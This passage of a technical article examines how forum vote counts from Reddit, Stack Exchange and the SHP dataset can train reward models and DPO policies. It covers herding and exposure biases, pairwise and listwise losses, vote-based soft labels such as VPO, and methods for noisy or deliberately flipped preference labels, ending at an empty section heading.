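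The researchers used an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. In their textbook example, living near a college makes people more likely to get a degree but should not otherwise affect their pay, so it can help isolate the effect of education. For votes, they used how soon an answer followed the question and whether it arrived first, second or third. An early answer has more time to collect votes, whatever its quality.

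They first predicted each answer's early score and position from its timing, then used these predictions instead of the real values to explain the later votes. The early period ended once a question's answers had received a set share of their total votes, from 5% to 30% depending on the version of the analysis.

On the English site, with the period ending at 5%, the estimated effect of early votes fell from 0.80 in the simple regression to 0.44, while the estimated effect of position rose from 0.22 to 0.40. Overall, simple regression overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and underestimated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. So much of what looks like herding is good answers continuing to do well. Some herding remains, though, and an answer's position on the page matters more than earlier studies had suggested.

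These figures are reliable only if an answer's timing affects later votes in no other way. But people who answer late can read and improve on earlier answers, and experts may answer faster than others. The researchers adjusted for each writer's reputation as a stand-in for expertise, though they admit it is not a very good one.

Reputation also biases votes, since Stack Exchange displays each writer's points and badges next to the answer. The instrument for reputation was the popularity of the questions the writer had answered before, because someone who happened to answer popular questions will have a better reputation without necessarily being a better writer. Points had little effect on votes, but gold badges had a large effect, 1.6 to 2.2 times the simple regression estimate.

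The effect of writers' badges on votes is one of the few biases that outsiders can correct fairly well. Badges are public, so a researcher can restrict the data to pairs of answers whose writers had similar badges when they posted. The effect of an answer's position on the page is harder to correct because estimates of it are averages for a whole site. Researchers can use them to adjust scores in bulk, but not to tell whether a particular answer owed its votes to its position.

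### Votes and independent judgements

Researchers can also test how well votes reflect people's preferences by asking people to judge the same items without seeing the scores. Glenski and colleagues did this in 2017 with an online game. Players saw two images from the same subreddit and picked the one they preferred. They then guessed which had scored higher, a step included mainly to make the game fun. The researchers collected 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair.

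The majority of players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Individual players chose the higher-scoring image only 54% of the time, because players disagreed with each other about many pairs. But when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the majority preferred the higher-scoring image in almost 90% of pairs. Among images in the top quarter, differences in score did very little to predict which one players preferred.

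The players judged pictures of dogs and landscapes, so the exact percentages may not hold for answers to questions. Voters on an answer may also know something about the subject, whereas regular Reddit users did no better in the game than people who never used the site. But the pattern fits the herding experiments well. Large gaps in votes mostly reflect real preferences, and small ones are close to noise. Scores were also more accurate in smaller subreddits. The researchers suggest this is because posts there depend less on the ranking algorithm to be noticed, but with only eight subreddits, the difference could be chance.

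In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI tested WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web before answering, on questions from Reddit's ELI5 forum. Paid raters preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Today's models are much stronger, so the number is now mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't prove that the voters chose badly, because they could only vote on the answers people had posted, and all of those may have been poor. A poor top answer matters more for a model that learns to imitate top answers than for a reward model, which needs only the order of the answers.

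For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of long answers and explain their choices. The experts cared about completeness as well as correctness, and no automatic measure of text quality reliably predicted which answer they preferred. The researchers recommend judging such qualities separately instead of giving one overall score. A forum vote combines them all, with no explanation from the voter.

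### What voters reward

In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to recover some of the missing reasons. They measured how the preferred answer differed from the other in SHP-2 pairs from the AskAcademia subreddit. They did the same for WebGPT comparisons, in which paid raters chose between model-written answers. For each factor, they counted the pairs in which the preferred answer had more of it, subtracted the pairs in which it had less, and divided by the total. A score of 0 means the factor has no connection with preference, and 1 means the answer with more of the factor was always preferred.

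| Factor | Votes on AskAcademia | Paid comparisons of WebGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the core question | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Share of facts that add helpful information | 0.193 | 0.085 |
| Number of facts | 0.162 | 0.072 |
| Length | 0.151 | 0.092 |
| Share of facts that may be false or misleading | 0.089 | −0.002 |
| Share of facts that conflict with the source text | −0.074 | −0.139 |

Voters and paid raters both cared most about whether the answer dealt with the question, but the connections are weak. A score of 0.151 for length means the longer answer won about 58% of the time. The two columns also cover different questions and different kinds of answers, so the gaps between them don't only reflect the difference between votes and paid labels.

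Oddly, AskAcademia's voters slightly preferred answers with more misleading facts, while the paid raters were indifferent. Part of the explanation may be humour. Oh and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the misleading claims, and when they checked its work, only 70% of the claims it had flagged were misleading. The false alarms were often exaggerations, such as "Your paper is now 100% more skimmable". People on a forum enjoy and upvote a line like that, but someone asking a chatbot for help with a paper may not want it.

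Voters may also lack the time or knowledge to check a claim. Dev and colleagues cite Glenski's finding that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on. Answers are easier to read because they appear on the page, but a confident mistake about tax law looks much like a correct statement to anyone who isn't a tax lawyer. Adjusting the scores can't fix this, because the votes contain no information about facts the voters didn't know. Developers have to check accuracy separately, with experts or with a model that can look things up.

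Length is easy to measure, so a researcher can correct for it by pairing answers of similar length or by including length as a separate term in the reward model. This can overcorrect, because a longer answer usually contains more facts, and some readers will have upvoted it for those. Jokes are harder to handle, but a language model could label them well enough to remove the obvious ones.

What counts as a good answer also depends on the community. Nearly a fifth of SHP comes from two subreddits with unusual customs. In changemyview, which supplies 41,646 pairs, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In asksciencefiction, which supplies 32,945, they discuss questions about fictional worlds. A reward model could learn from the first that a good reply disagrees with the user, and from the second that an invented explanation is fine if it fits the story. Either lesson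 would be wrong for a question about medication, though it suits the forum it came from. Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one.

Developers can largely correct this bias because every pair comes with the name of its forum. They can leave out communities whose customs don't suit their product, or include the forum's name in the reward model's input so that it can learn different standards for each forum.

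### Who votes

Most readers never vote. UPI (2013) reported that the comments in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues had more than 10 million views but only 308,515 ratings, or about one rating for every 32 views. Those who do vote probably have stronger feelings, since people are more likely to rate items they care about. The approval rate of 5% or 10% in the example of answers A and B is therefore the share of readers who liked the answer enough to upvote it, and many of the others may have liked it too.

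Even fewer people vote on new posts, and these early votes help decide which posts others see. In a questionnaire that Glenski and colleagues gave to their players, most of whom probably came from Reddit, 63% said they voted on posts, but only 13% said they voted in the section for new posts. This minority therefore has a disproportionate influence on which threads become popular enough to enter a dataset like SHP.

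Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking, developed countries, as Stanford notes, and no figures exist for individual subreddits. A cooking forum full of Americans may reward recipes in cups and ounces, which are little use to a cook in India. Pollsters correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this requires knowing who gave each answer. Forum votes are anonymous, so researchers cannot reweight them. They can choose forums whose readers resemble the model's future users, and pay for explicit labels from people those forums miss.

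## Training objectives for ranked answers

After choosing forums and filtering answers, researchers need a training objective, a formula that determines how much each answer or pair of answers changes the model. Most objectives use only the order of the scores. Some also use the gaps between scores, which contain more information about people's preferences but are also more affected by exposure and herding.

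*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from the Stanford dataset SHP. A baker had cut the sugar in a cheesecake by almost half and asked why recipes contain so much. The top comment, with a score of 101, explained that sugar balances the rich ingredients. Comments from two people who also use less sugar scored 15 and 14, and one from a pastry chef in Brazil scored 9. Most readers would probably find the first comment much better than the other three, and those three about equally good. A training objective that uses only the order of the comments treats the difference between 15 and 14 the same as the difference between 101 and 15.

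### Splitting the ranking into pairs

If the posting times allow it, the four comments in the sugar thread make six preference pairs, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to each. In general, n comments make up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A thread of 50 comments can therefore make 1,225 pairs, about 200 times as many as the sugar thread, with only 12.5 times as many comments. Each comment in the longer thread can appear in 49 pairs, which makes it easy for the model to memorise.

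The usual remedy is to cap the number of pairs per post. Cho and colleagues used at most five, as did Stanford researchers in their own test. Another option, which uses all the comments but takes more computing, is to keep every pair and divide the thread's total loss by the number of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues did this with their contractors' rankings after finding that a reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled the pairs together.

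Training for only one epoch (one pass through the data) also helps, because if a comment appears in 49 pairs, the model already sees it 49 times in that pass. Askell and colleagues were especially careful, sampling one pair per question and training for exactly one epoch on each source.

A threshold on the score ratio removes the least certain pairs. Stanford's suggested minimum of 2 keeps three of the six sugar pairs, and the 101-point comment is the chosen one in all three. Stanford's improvement on AskCulinary was on test pairs with ratios below 3.5. That range includes ratios below 2, which the threshold had excluded from training, so cleaner labels seem to have helped more than training on close pairs would have. But Stanford introduced the cap of five at the same time, so the gain may have come from the cap.

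### Treating the ranking as a whole

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length. It assumes that people build a ranking from the top, choosing the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For three answers:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

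If the rewards for answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.665, and B then beats C with probability 0.731, so the correct order has a probability of about 0.49. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives 0.731 for A over B, 0.731 for B over C and 0.881 for A over C, which multiply to about 0.47.

Both calculations include the same 0.731 for B over C, so they differ only in the chance that A beats both of the others. Plackett–Luce gives 0.665 for this, while multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives 0.644. Multiplication treats A's two wins as independent, as if different people had made the comparisons. In one person's ranking they are connected, because someone who likes A enough to put it above B will probably put it above C too. Independent comparisons can also form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, which cannot occur in a ranking.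 With these rewards, the pairwise calculation gives such cycles a total probability of 0.13.

The choice of objective hardly matters for three answers, since the losses are 0.72 and 0.75. It matters more for long threads. Treating a ranking of 50 comments as 49 choices instead of 1,225 comparisons gives a busy thread less influence, even without a cap.

But Plackett–Luce needs a complete order, which forum data can rarely supply without reintroducing exposure bias. In the earlier example of three comments, SHP's time rule accepted only one of the three pairs, and ranking all three comments by score would bring back the other two. A researcher could limit ranking to groups in which each comment scored higher than the one posted before it, but long groups of this kind must be rare. The forum order also comes from many people who each voted on a few comments, so neither model describes how it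 arose.

### Direct preference optimisation

A developer can use either loss to train a reward model and then train the policy by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is a high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

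maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], over answers y written by the policy π

The derivation begins by finding the best possible policy for a given reward. Consider this candidate:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

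Putting this into the goal turns it into:

β log Z(x) − β × the average of log[π(y|x) / π\*(y|x)]

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The average on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards answers with high rewards. If π₀ is equally likely to write two answers with rewards of 2 and 1, π\* writes the better one e^(1/β) times as often as the other, or 2.7 times as often when β is 1 and 7.4 times when β is 0.5.

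Nobody can compute Z(x), because it covers every text the model could write. However, the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. DPO then puts the policy being trained in place of π\*. If r̂ = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is an answer's implicit reward, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r̂_chosen − r̂_rejected)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the policy itself as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as reinforcement learning with PPO.

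DPO usually starts from a model that could have written the answers in the pairs. When the answers come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the model to imitate the chosen ones. With forum data, the model therefore learns to imitate the more popular comments, some of which are jokes, before it trains on the comparisons.

### What a wrong label does

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

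gradient = −β × σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Training moves against this gradient, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A wrong label swaps the two answers, so training makes the worse one more likely. The σ term sets the weight of each pair. At the start both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the better answer's implicit reward later exceeds the worse one's by 2. The pair then has a weight of 0.12 if its label is correct and 0.88 if it is wrong, which is more than seven times as large.

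Occasional labeling errors usually weaken the preference a model learns without reversing it. If one in ten labels on similar pairs is wrong, the effects of the correct and incorrect labels balance at a reward difference of about 2.2, where the model predicts the correct label with probability 0.9. A bias is more dangerous because it can make most of the labels wrong for a whole class of answers, such as confident mistakes about tax law. The model then learns the wrong preference, and more votes with the same bias reinforce it.

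The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, so repeated training on a mislabeled pair can keep widening the gap in the wrong direction. If no other pair resembles it, nothing offsets the error. This is another reason to stop after one epoch.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage by using the fact that these weights add up to 1 whatever the policy has learned, as 0.12 and 0.88 do in the example. Flipping a label therefore changes the gradient by an amount that depends only on β and on how much the two answers' features differ, at least for log-linear policies, a simplified kind that scores answers from fixed features. Developers can calculate this amount before training and then remove the K pairs with the largest potential impact, or reduce their weight.

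Yang and colleagues tested a method that removes the pairs with the most different answers, using SHP and two other datasets. The method protects against someone who deliberately reverses labels, a threat that forums face when groups coordinate their votes. It is less suited to ordinary voting errors, because the pairs it removes do not necessarily have doubtful labels and may include some of the clearest comparisons.

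### Listwise training for policies

DPO's implicit rewards can also be used in the Plackett–Luce formula, because Z(x) cancels there too. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) describes a similar method, PRO, which trains the policy on a ranking of n answers. It contrasts the best answer with all the others, then the second-best with those below it, and so on. PRO also adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the top answer, which helps preserve the quality of the policy's writing.

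Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, compared such methods with losses from research on search engines. They object that most methods ignore the size of the gaps. Answers with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same training signal as answers with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. (A version of PRO does take gaps between a reward model's scores into account.)

Their preferred method, LiPO-λ, still adds up a loss over pairs but gives each pair its own weight:

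weight = |G_i − G_j| × |1/log(1 + rank_i) − 1/log(1 + rank_j)|, where G = 2^label − 1

The first factor is larger when the two labels are further apart. The second depends on where the policy currently ranks the answers, and it gives the most weight to mistakes near the top. If the gaps in G are equal, swapping the answers in places 1 and 2 gets about 20 times as much weight as swapping those in places 7 and 8.

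In the main experiment, a policy with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a larger reward model compared them all to produce the labels. Liu and colleagues then measured how often another language model preferred the trained policy's answers to reference answers from the dataset. They also asked people which of the three methods gave the best answer.

| Loss | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, dialogue | People's first choice, summaries | People's first choice, dialogue |
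|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett–Luce (DPO's listwise form and PRO) | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

Treating the ranking as a whole therefore helped only when combined with a weighting that used the labels' values and the answers' positions. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) also reports better results with its own listwise loss than with the plain Plackett–Luce loss, with scores of 87.5 and 83.5 on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

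These results don't carry over directly to votes. Liu and colleagues assume that the reward model's labels are reliable, whereas the gap between two forum scores also depends on exposure and herding. They also tested LiPO-λ on human rankings of three answers per prompt, where it won 27.1% of comparisons and DPO won 25.5%. But the validation set had only 155 prompts, so the difference amounts to two or three prompts.

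### Using vote counts as the strength of a preference

A developer who trusts the size of the gaps can build it into the loss for each pair. One way is to require a margin m between the two rewards:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If the current reward difference is 1, a margin of 1 raises the gradient's weight from 0.27 to 0.5, so training continues to push the two rewards apart. The margin could be large for a pair of answers with scores of 101 and 9, and close to zero for a pair with scores of 15 and 14.

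Margins are difficult to set. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes learning them from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. Models trained with randomised judgements did worse on most measures, so the original judgements contained useful information. Forum scores could provide such comparisons without extra labelling, since 101 votes against 9 is a stronger result than 15 against 14 in the same thread.

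Soft labels are another way to express strength. An ordinary label states that the chosen answer is preferred with probability 1. A soft label replaces this with a smaller probability p:

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ), where Δ = r_chosen − r_rejected

The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference Δ is now p − σ(Δ). It reaches zero when Δ = log[p/(1 − p)], and above this value training reduces the difference. With p at 0.6, for example, the difference settles at about 0.41. Soft labels therefore also prevent the reward difference from growing without limit, which can happen with an isolated pair in DPO.

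VPO, short for vote-based preference optimisation, calculates p from both vote counts. Cho and colleagues begin with a symmetric prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to c, which expresses no initial preference for either answer. They then treat v₁ and v₂ as the numbers of people who chose each answer, and take the average of the resulting distribution:

p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

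They set c to 1, which is like adding one imaginary vote for each answer. The table shows the results for some pairs of scores. The last column instead shows the probability that a majority of people prefer the first answer, calculated under the same assumptions.

| Scores | VPO's target p | Reward difference at which training stops | Probability that a majority prefers the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
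| 101 and 9 | 0.91 | 2.32 | over 0.99 |
| 15 and 14 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 14 and 9 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 400 and 200 | 0.666 | 0.69 | over 0.99 |

VPO separates 101 votes against 9 from 15 against 14, as intended, but it barely distinguishes 4 against 2 from 400 against 200. The target rises only from 0.625 to 0.666, although a two-vote lead could easily be luck and a 200-vote lead could not. VPO also treats 4 against 2 as a stronger preference than 14 against 9.

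The value p estimates the share of people who prefer the first answer, and two-thirds is a reasonable estimate whether the votes are 400 to 200 or 4 to 2. VPO takes the average, which discards how certain the estimate is. If each vote were a real comparison, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would count the first pair 600 times and the second six times, whereas VPO counts each pair once. A better design might keep the soft label, which represents divided opinion, and add a weight that rises with the number of votes and then levels off.

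Cho and colleagues tested VPO on SHP, with at most five pairs per post. GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model's answers to 805 general instructions against those of the model before preference training. LLaMA 7B trained with ordinary DPO won only 32.7% of these comparisons, so the training had made it worse. When trained using DPO with VPO's targets, it won 55.4%. With the same target of 0.7 for every pair, it won 52.1%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from softening the labels rather than from the votes.

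With a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, the vote-based targets raised DPO's win rate from 55.9% to 57.1%, but this gain could be due to variation between training runs. Lowering c from 1 to 0.3 barely changes the targets (the target for a vote of 4 against 2 rises from 0.625 to 0.652), yet the win rate fell to 49.1%. A drop that large from such a small change suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

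### Net scores are not head-to-head votes

VPO's formula treats each vote as a choice between the two answers. On Reddit, people vote on each comment separately, so they can upvote both or neither. Suppose 400 readers upvote one answer and 200 of them also upvote the other. VPO's formula gives an estimate that about a third of people prefer the second answer, even though all 200 readers who upvoted only one answer chose the first.

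Cho and colleagues also used SHP's net scores directly as vote counts, so a divisive answer can count the same as one that nobody downvoted. The extra point in each score has a smaller effect, making a c of 1 work like a c of 2 on the net votes and pulling the targets for low scores slightly closer to 0.5.

Exposure causes a larger error. SHP's rule about posting times is meant to get the direction of a preference right, but it doesn't correct the preference's size. Suppose 1,000 people read an early comment that scored 40, and 500 read a later one that scored 60. VPO's target is 0.60. If 1,000 people had also read the later comment, it would have scored about 120, and the target would have been 0.75. Since the chosen comment in SHP is never the earlier one and usually had fewer readers, exposure probably makes VPO underestimate the strength of many preferences. Herding can exaggerate it,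 and nobody can calculate the net effect from the public data.

Vote-based targets can also strengthen a bias toward longer answers. In SHP, comments that won by a large gap were about 14% longer than those that won by a small one. Cho and colleagues found that VPO models trained on SHP wrote longer answers than models trained with the ordinary losses, and they took this as evidence that the method worked. VPO did learn more from the large gaps, but readers may not want longer answers.

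The formula suits paid annotation much better because annotators actually choose between two answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes soft labels made from these judgements, with a tie counting as half a vote for each answer. For example, an answer with three votes and one tie gets a label of 3.5/4, or 0.875.

*ResponseRank* (2025) reports an experiment that used agreement between annotators as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers expected this clean signal to work well, but concluded from the results that soft labels are hard to use effectively. Their own method learns from rankings of preference strength instead of exact values. This seems sensible for votes, because it requires only that larger vote gaps usually mean stronger preferences.

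*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a way to check that weaker assumption. The researchers took pairs that several people had graded from slightly to much better, set one person's judgement aside, and tested whether it was more likely to agree with the others' judgements when those were strong. The results supported using the strengths, but did not show that the steps between grades were equal or that the grades matched real probabilities. A forum could run the same test on its individual votes, and outside researchers could run a version by paying people to compare a sample of pairs.

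### Good and bad instead of better and worse

Askell and colleagues instead removed information from the ranking. They labelled one answer in each pair "good" and the other "bad", and the reward model never compared the two directly.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" compared pre-training on ranked pairs with pre-training on good/bad labels, using votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that removed suspected vandalism. The models were then trained on other tasks, including paid comparisons of summaries, choosing the most plausible ending to a story, and ethical judgements. Models that had started with good/bad labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than those that had started with ranked pairs after 500 pairs of new data, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000. The results varied considerably between tasks.

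Their explanation is that the ranking of answers differs between tasks, so a reward model that has learned Reddit's exact order has to unlearn part of it before it can learn another, while a rough division into good and bad leaves less to unlearn. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order. They pre-trained models on copies of this order with 10 to 640 pairs of symbols swapped, then trained them on the original. The more pairs they swapped, the more data the models needed to learn the correct order. With enough swaps, pre-training was worse than none. Dividing the symbols into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking.

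A detailed ranking is better when it closely matches the final task. Forum votes usually don't match closely when a developer wants a general assistant, so the good/bad form is safer. But its advantage shrinks as explicit labels accumulate, and Askell and colleagues measured it only after further training. A developer who uses votes alone has no further training to correct the model, and so needs votes that rank two decent answers correctly.

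The researchers also found that training only on comparisons transferred poorly and was often worse than skipping this stage. Adding a term that trained the model to predict the text of the better answer solved the problem. They suspect that a model trained on comparisons alone relies on trivial clues, such as length or common words, and that predicting the text forces it to learn more about the language.

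### Allowing for wrong labels

Researchers have more recently tried to estimate which labels are wrong while training on them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in wrong labels can reduce a model's win rate by 30%. Earlier corrections assumed that every label had the same chance of being wrong. One of these, conservative DPO, simply lowers every pair's target from 1 to 1 − ε. Xu and colleagues instead give each pair its own error probability ε, so the chance of seeing the recorded label becomes:

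P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the policy assigns to that label before allowing for errors. Suppose the policy prefers the rejected answer by a reward difference of 2, which makes p about 0.12. In ordinary DPO this pair has a weight of 0.88. With an ε of 0.1 the weight falls to 0.43, and with an ε of 0.3 it falls to 0.12. When ε is 0.5 the pair has no effect, and when ε is above 0.5 training reverses the label.

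A small model estimates ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their implicit rewards. In tests, Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with this method identified the better answer in 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% when trained with DPO. But the artificial errors depended on the same kinds of features that the method uses. Votes have other sources of error, so a version for forums would need features such as the time between two comments or the number of comments in the thread.

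Other methods rely more directly on what the policy already predicts. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from a score, between −1 and 1, of how well the model and the label agree. A reward difference of 2 gives 0.76 if the label agrees with the model and −0.76 if it doesn't. A low score may mean that the label is wrong or that the model has something to learn. If training ignores labels that contradict the model, it preserves the model's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

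A bias that most voters share is even harder to detect this way. If readers consistently upvote confident mistakes, a model trained on their votes learns to predict those wrong labels, so they don't look like errors. Xu and colleagues' proof that the estimates of ε quickly become accurate has the same limit, because it assumes a policy or reward model that already predicts the true preferences. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a systematic error as well as random ones, by reversing labels so that shorter answers tend to win, but vote data is more likely to favor longer answers.

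Explicit labels offer a way out, because they provide a judgement that doesn't depend on the votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* describes training a small model on a fraction of a dataset's human labels and using it to label the rest. The loss for each new pair is then multiplied by the small model's confidence:

weight = 2 × [σ(score_chosen − score_rejected) − 0.5]

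Pairs that the small model scores equally get a weight of 0, and pairs whose scores differ by 3 get 0.91. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a larger model trained this way with either 30% or 20% of the human labels did better than one trained by ordinary DPO on all of them. Each result comes from a single training run, and another reward model judged the answers.

That experiment discarded the original labels on the remaining pairs, but a developer with forum data could keep the votes and use the small model to check them. The developer would give a high weight to pairs where the votes and the model agree, and could have people review pairs where the two strongly favor different answers. A few thousand paid comparisons might then improve the labels on hundreds of thousands of pairs, though only for the kinds of questions that the paid comparisons cover.

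## How well models trained on votes predict other human preferences

Researchers can test whether a reward model trained on votes predicts unseen votes or judgements that other people made elsewhere. High accuracy is easier to reach on unseen votes, because learning a forum's habits as well as its standards improves those predictions. But a developer who wants to spend less on paid comparisons needs a model that predicts what users will think of a chatbot's answers.

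### Early results

In 2021 Askell and colleagues tested whether votes help a reward model learn from explicit labels. They pre-trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on their forum and Wikipedia pairs, about 70% of which came from Stack Exchange. They then trained these and other models, which had not seen the forum data, on small sets of labelled comparisons. With 500 comparisons, the pre-training clearly improved accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, but less.

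These results are averages over tests with summaries, story endings and ethical questions, and only the summary tests involved people's preferences between two pieces of writing. So the experiment showed that votes make a large model quicker to train as a judge of text, but it provided little evidence about whether forum voters and chatbot users like the same answers.

SteamSHP, a pair of reward models that Stanford released with SHP, came closer to a test of votes alone, though Stanford also trained both models on Anthropic's paid comparisons of helpfulness. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 72.8% accuracy on held-out data, and the 780-million-parameter model reached 72.0%. Stanford expects a similar model trained only on SHP to reach 72 to 73%, with accuracy on individual subreddits ranging from 65% to 80%.

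An overall accuracy of 72% depends partly on how many of the test pairs have close scores. Lopsided votes are easier to predict, so Stanford recommends reporting accuracy separately for different score ratios. The figure covers only posts and comments short enough for the model to read in full. Accuracy drops when the forum changes, for example when a model trained on AskCulinary predicts votes on car repairs. A model can also reach 72% partly by recognising late comments or jokes, which doesn't help it judge a chatbot.

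StackLLaMA, from 2023, is a policy trained on Stack Exchange votes. Training a policy is harder than predicting votes because the reward model has to score machine-written answers that no forum user has voted on.

### Three forums compared

Two years later, Alibaba's Qwen team ran a much larger study, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. They tested the trained models on five benchmarks, none of which uses forum votes. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the better answer; guessing would give 50%. ArmoRM is an openly available reward model trained on conventional preference data.

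| Test | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Correct over incorrect answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, so the first row comes closest to what a developer wants to know. The second row uses questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. GPT-4 made most of the judgements in RMB, and people checked them. RewardBench and RM-Bench mix several kinds of test, including some that use answers with planted mistakes.

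The model trained on Stack Exchange votes beat those trained on other forums on every benchmark, and beat ArmoRM on two of the five. This is impressive for data that cost nothing to label, though ArmoRM started from a different language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The model trained on Reddit votes predicted chatbot users' choices only slightly better than chance. Wang and colleagues don't describe selecting particular subreddits, so a more careful collection like SHP might do better.

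Models trained only on votes about mathematics did about as well as models trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange, even at predicting the choices of ordinary chatbot users. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over from one subject to another. Stanford's results on unrelated subreddits seem to contradict this, but Stack Exchange's sites share one set of rules about what an answer should be, whereas each subreddit has its own customs. How well preferences carry over probably depends more on whether forums share a standard than on whether they share a subject. Stanford's model was also older and smaller, and may have relied more on the vocabulary of each forum.

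Another result from Wang and colleagues casts doubt on the advice to use only pairs with large gaps in votes. They trained separate models on Stack Exchange pairs with different gaps. The model trained on answers one or two points apart predicted 63.1% of Arena users' choices, and the one trained on answers at least 11 points apart predicted 62.5%. The narrow-gap model scored about 5 points lower on RewardBench but 4 points higher on RM-Bench. Close votes are often wrong about a particular pair, but with enough pairs the random errors mostly cancel out.

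Wang and colleagues scored each answer by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes and adding one point if the asker had accepted it. They then sampled two answers with different scores. Their data appendix mentions no control for posting times, so some answers must have scored higher because they were posted first and had more exposure. A reward model's input is only the text, so an early start biases it only if early answers read differently from late ones, for example because people wrote them in a hurry. Training another model on pairs that pass SHP's time rule would show how much this matters.

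Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to filter the votes, dropping every pair that the model ranked differently from the voters. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% for the model trained on Quora votes, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for the one trained on Stack Exchange votes. They suggest that Stack Exchange's stricter moderation had already made its votes more reliable.

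But the filter would improve even random labels. It would keep the pairs that happened to match the reward model's scores, and a new model trained on them would learn to copy the reward model. The researchers found signs of this copying when they trained models on the discarded pairs. On questions with known answers, these models picked the incorrect answer about 64% of the time. Wang and colleagues decided that filtering replaces the crowd's judgement with the reward model's scores, so they did not filter the votes.

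### More votes and larger models

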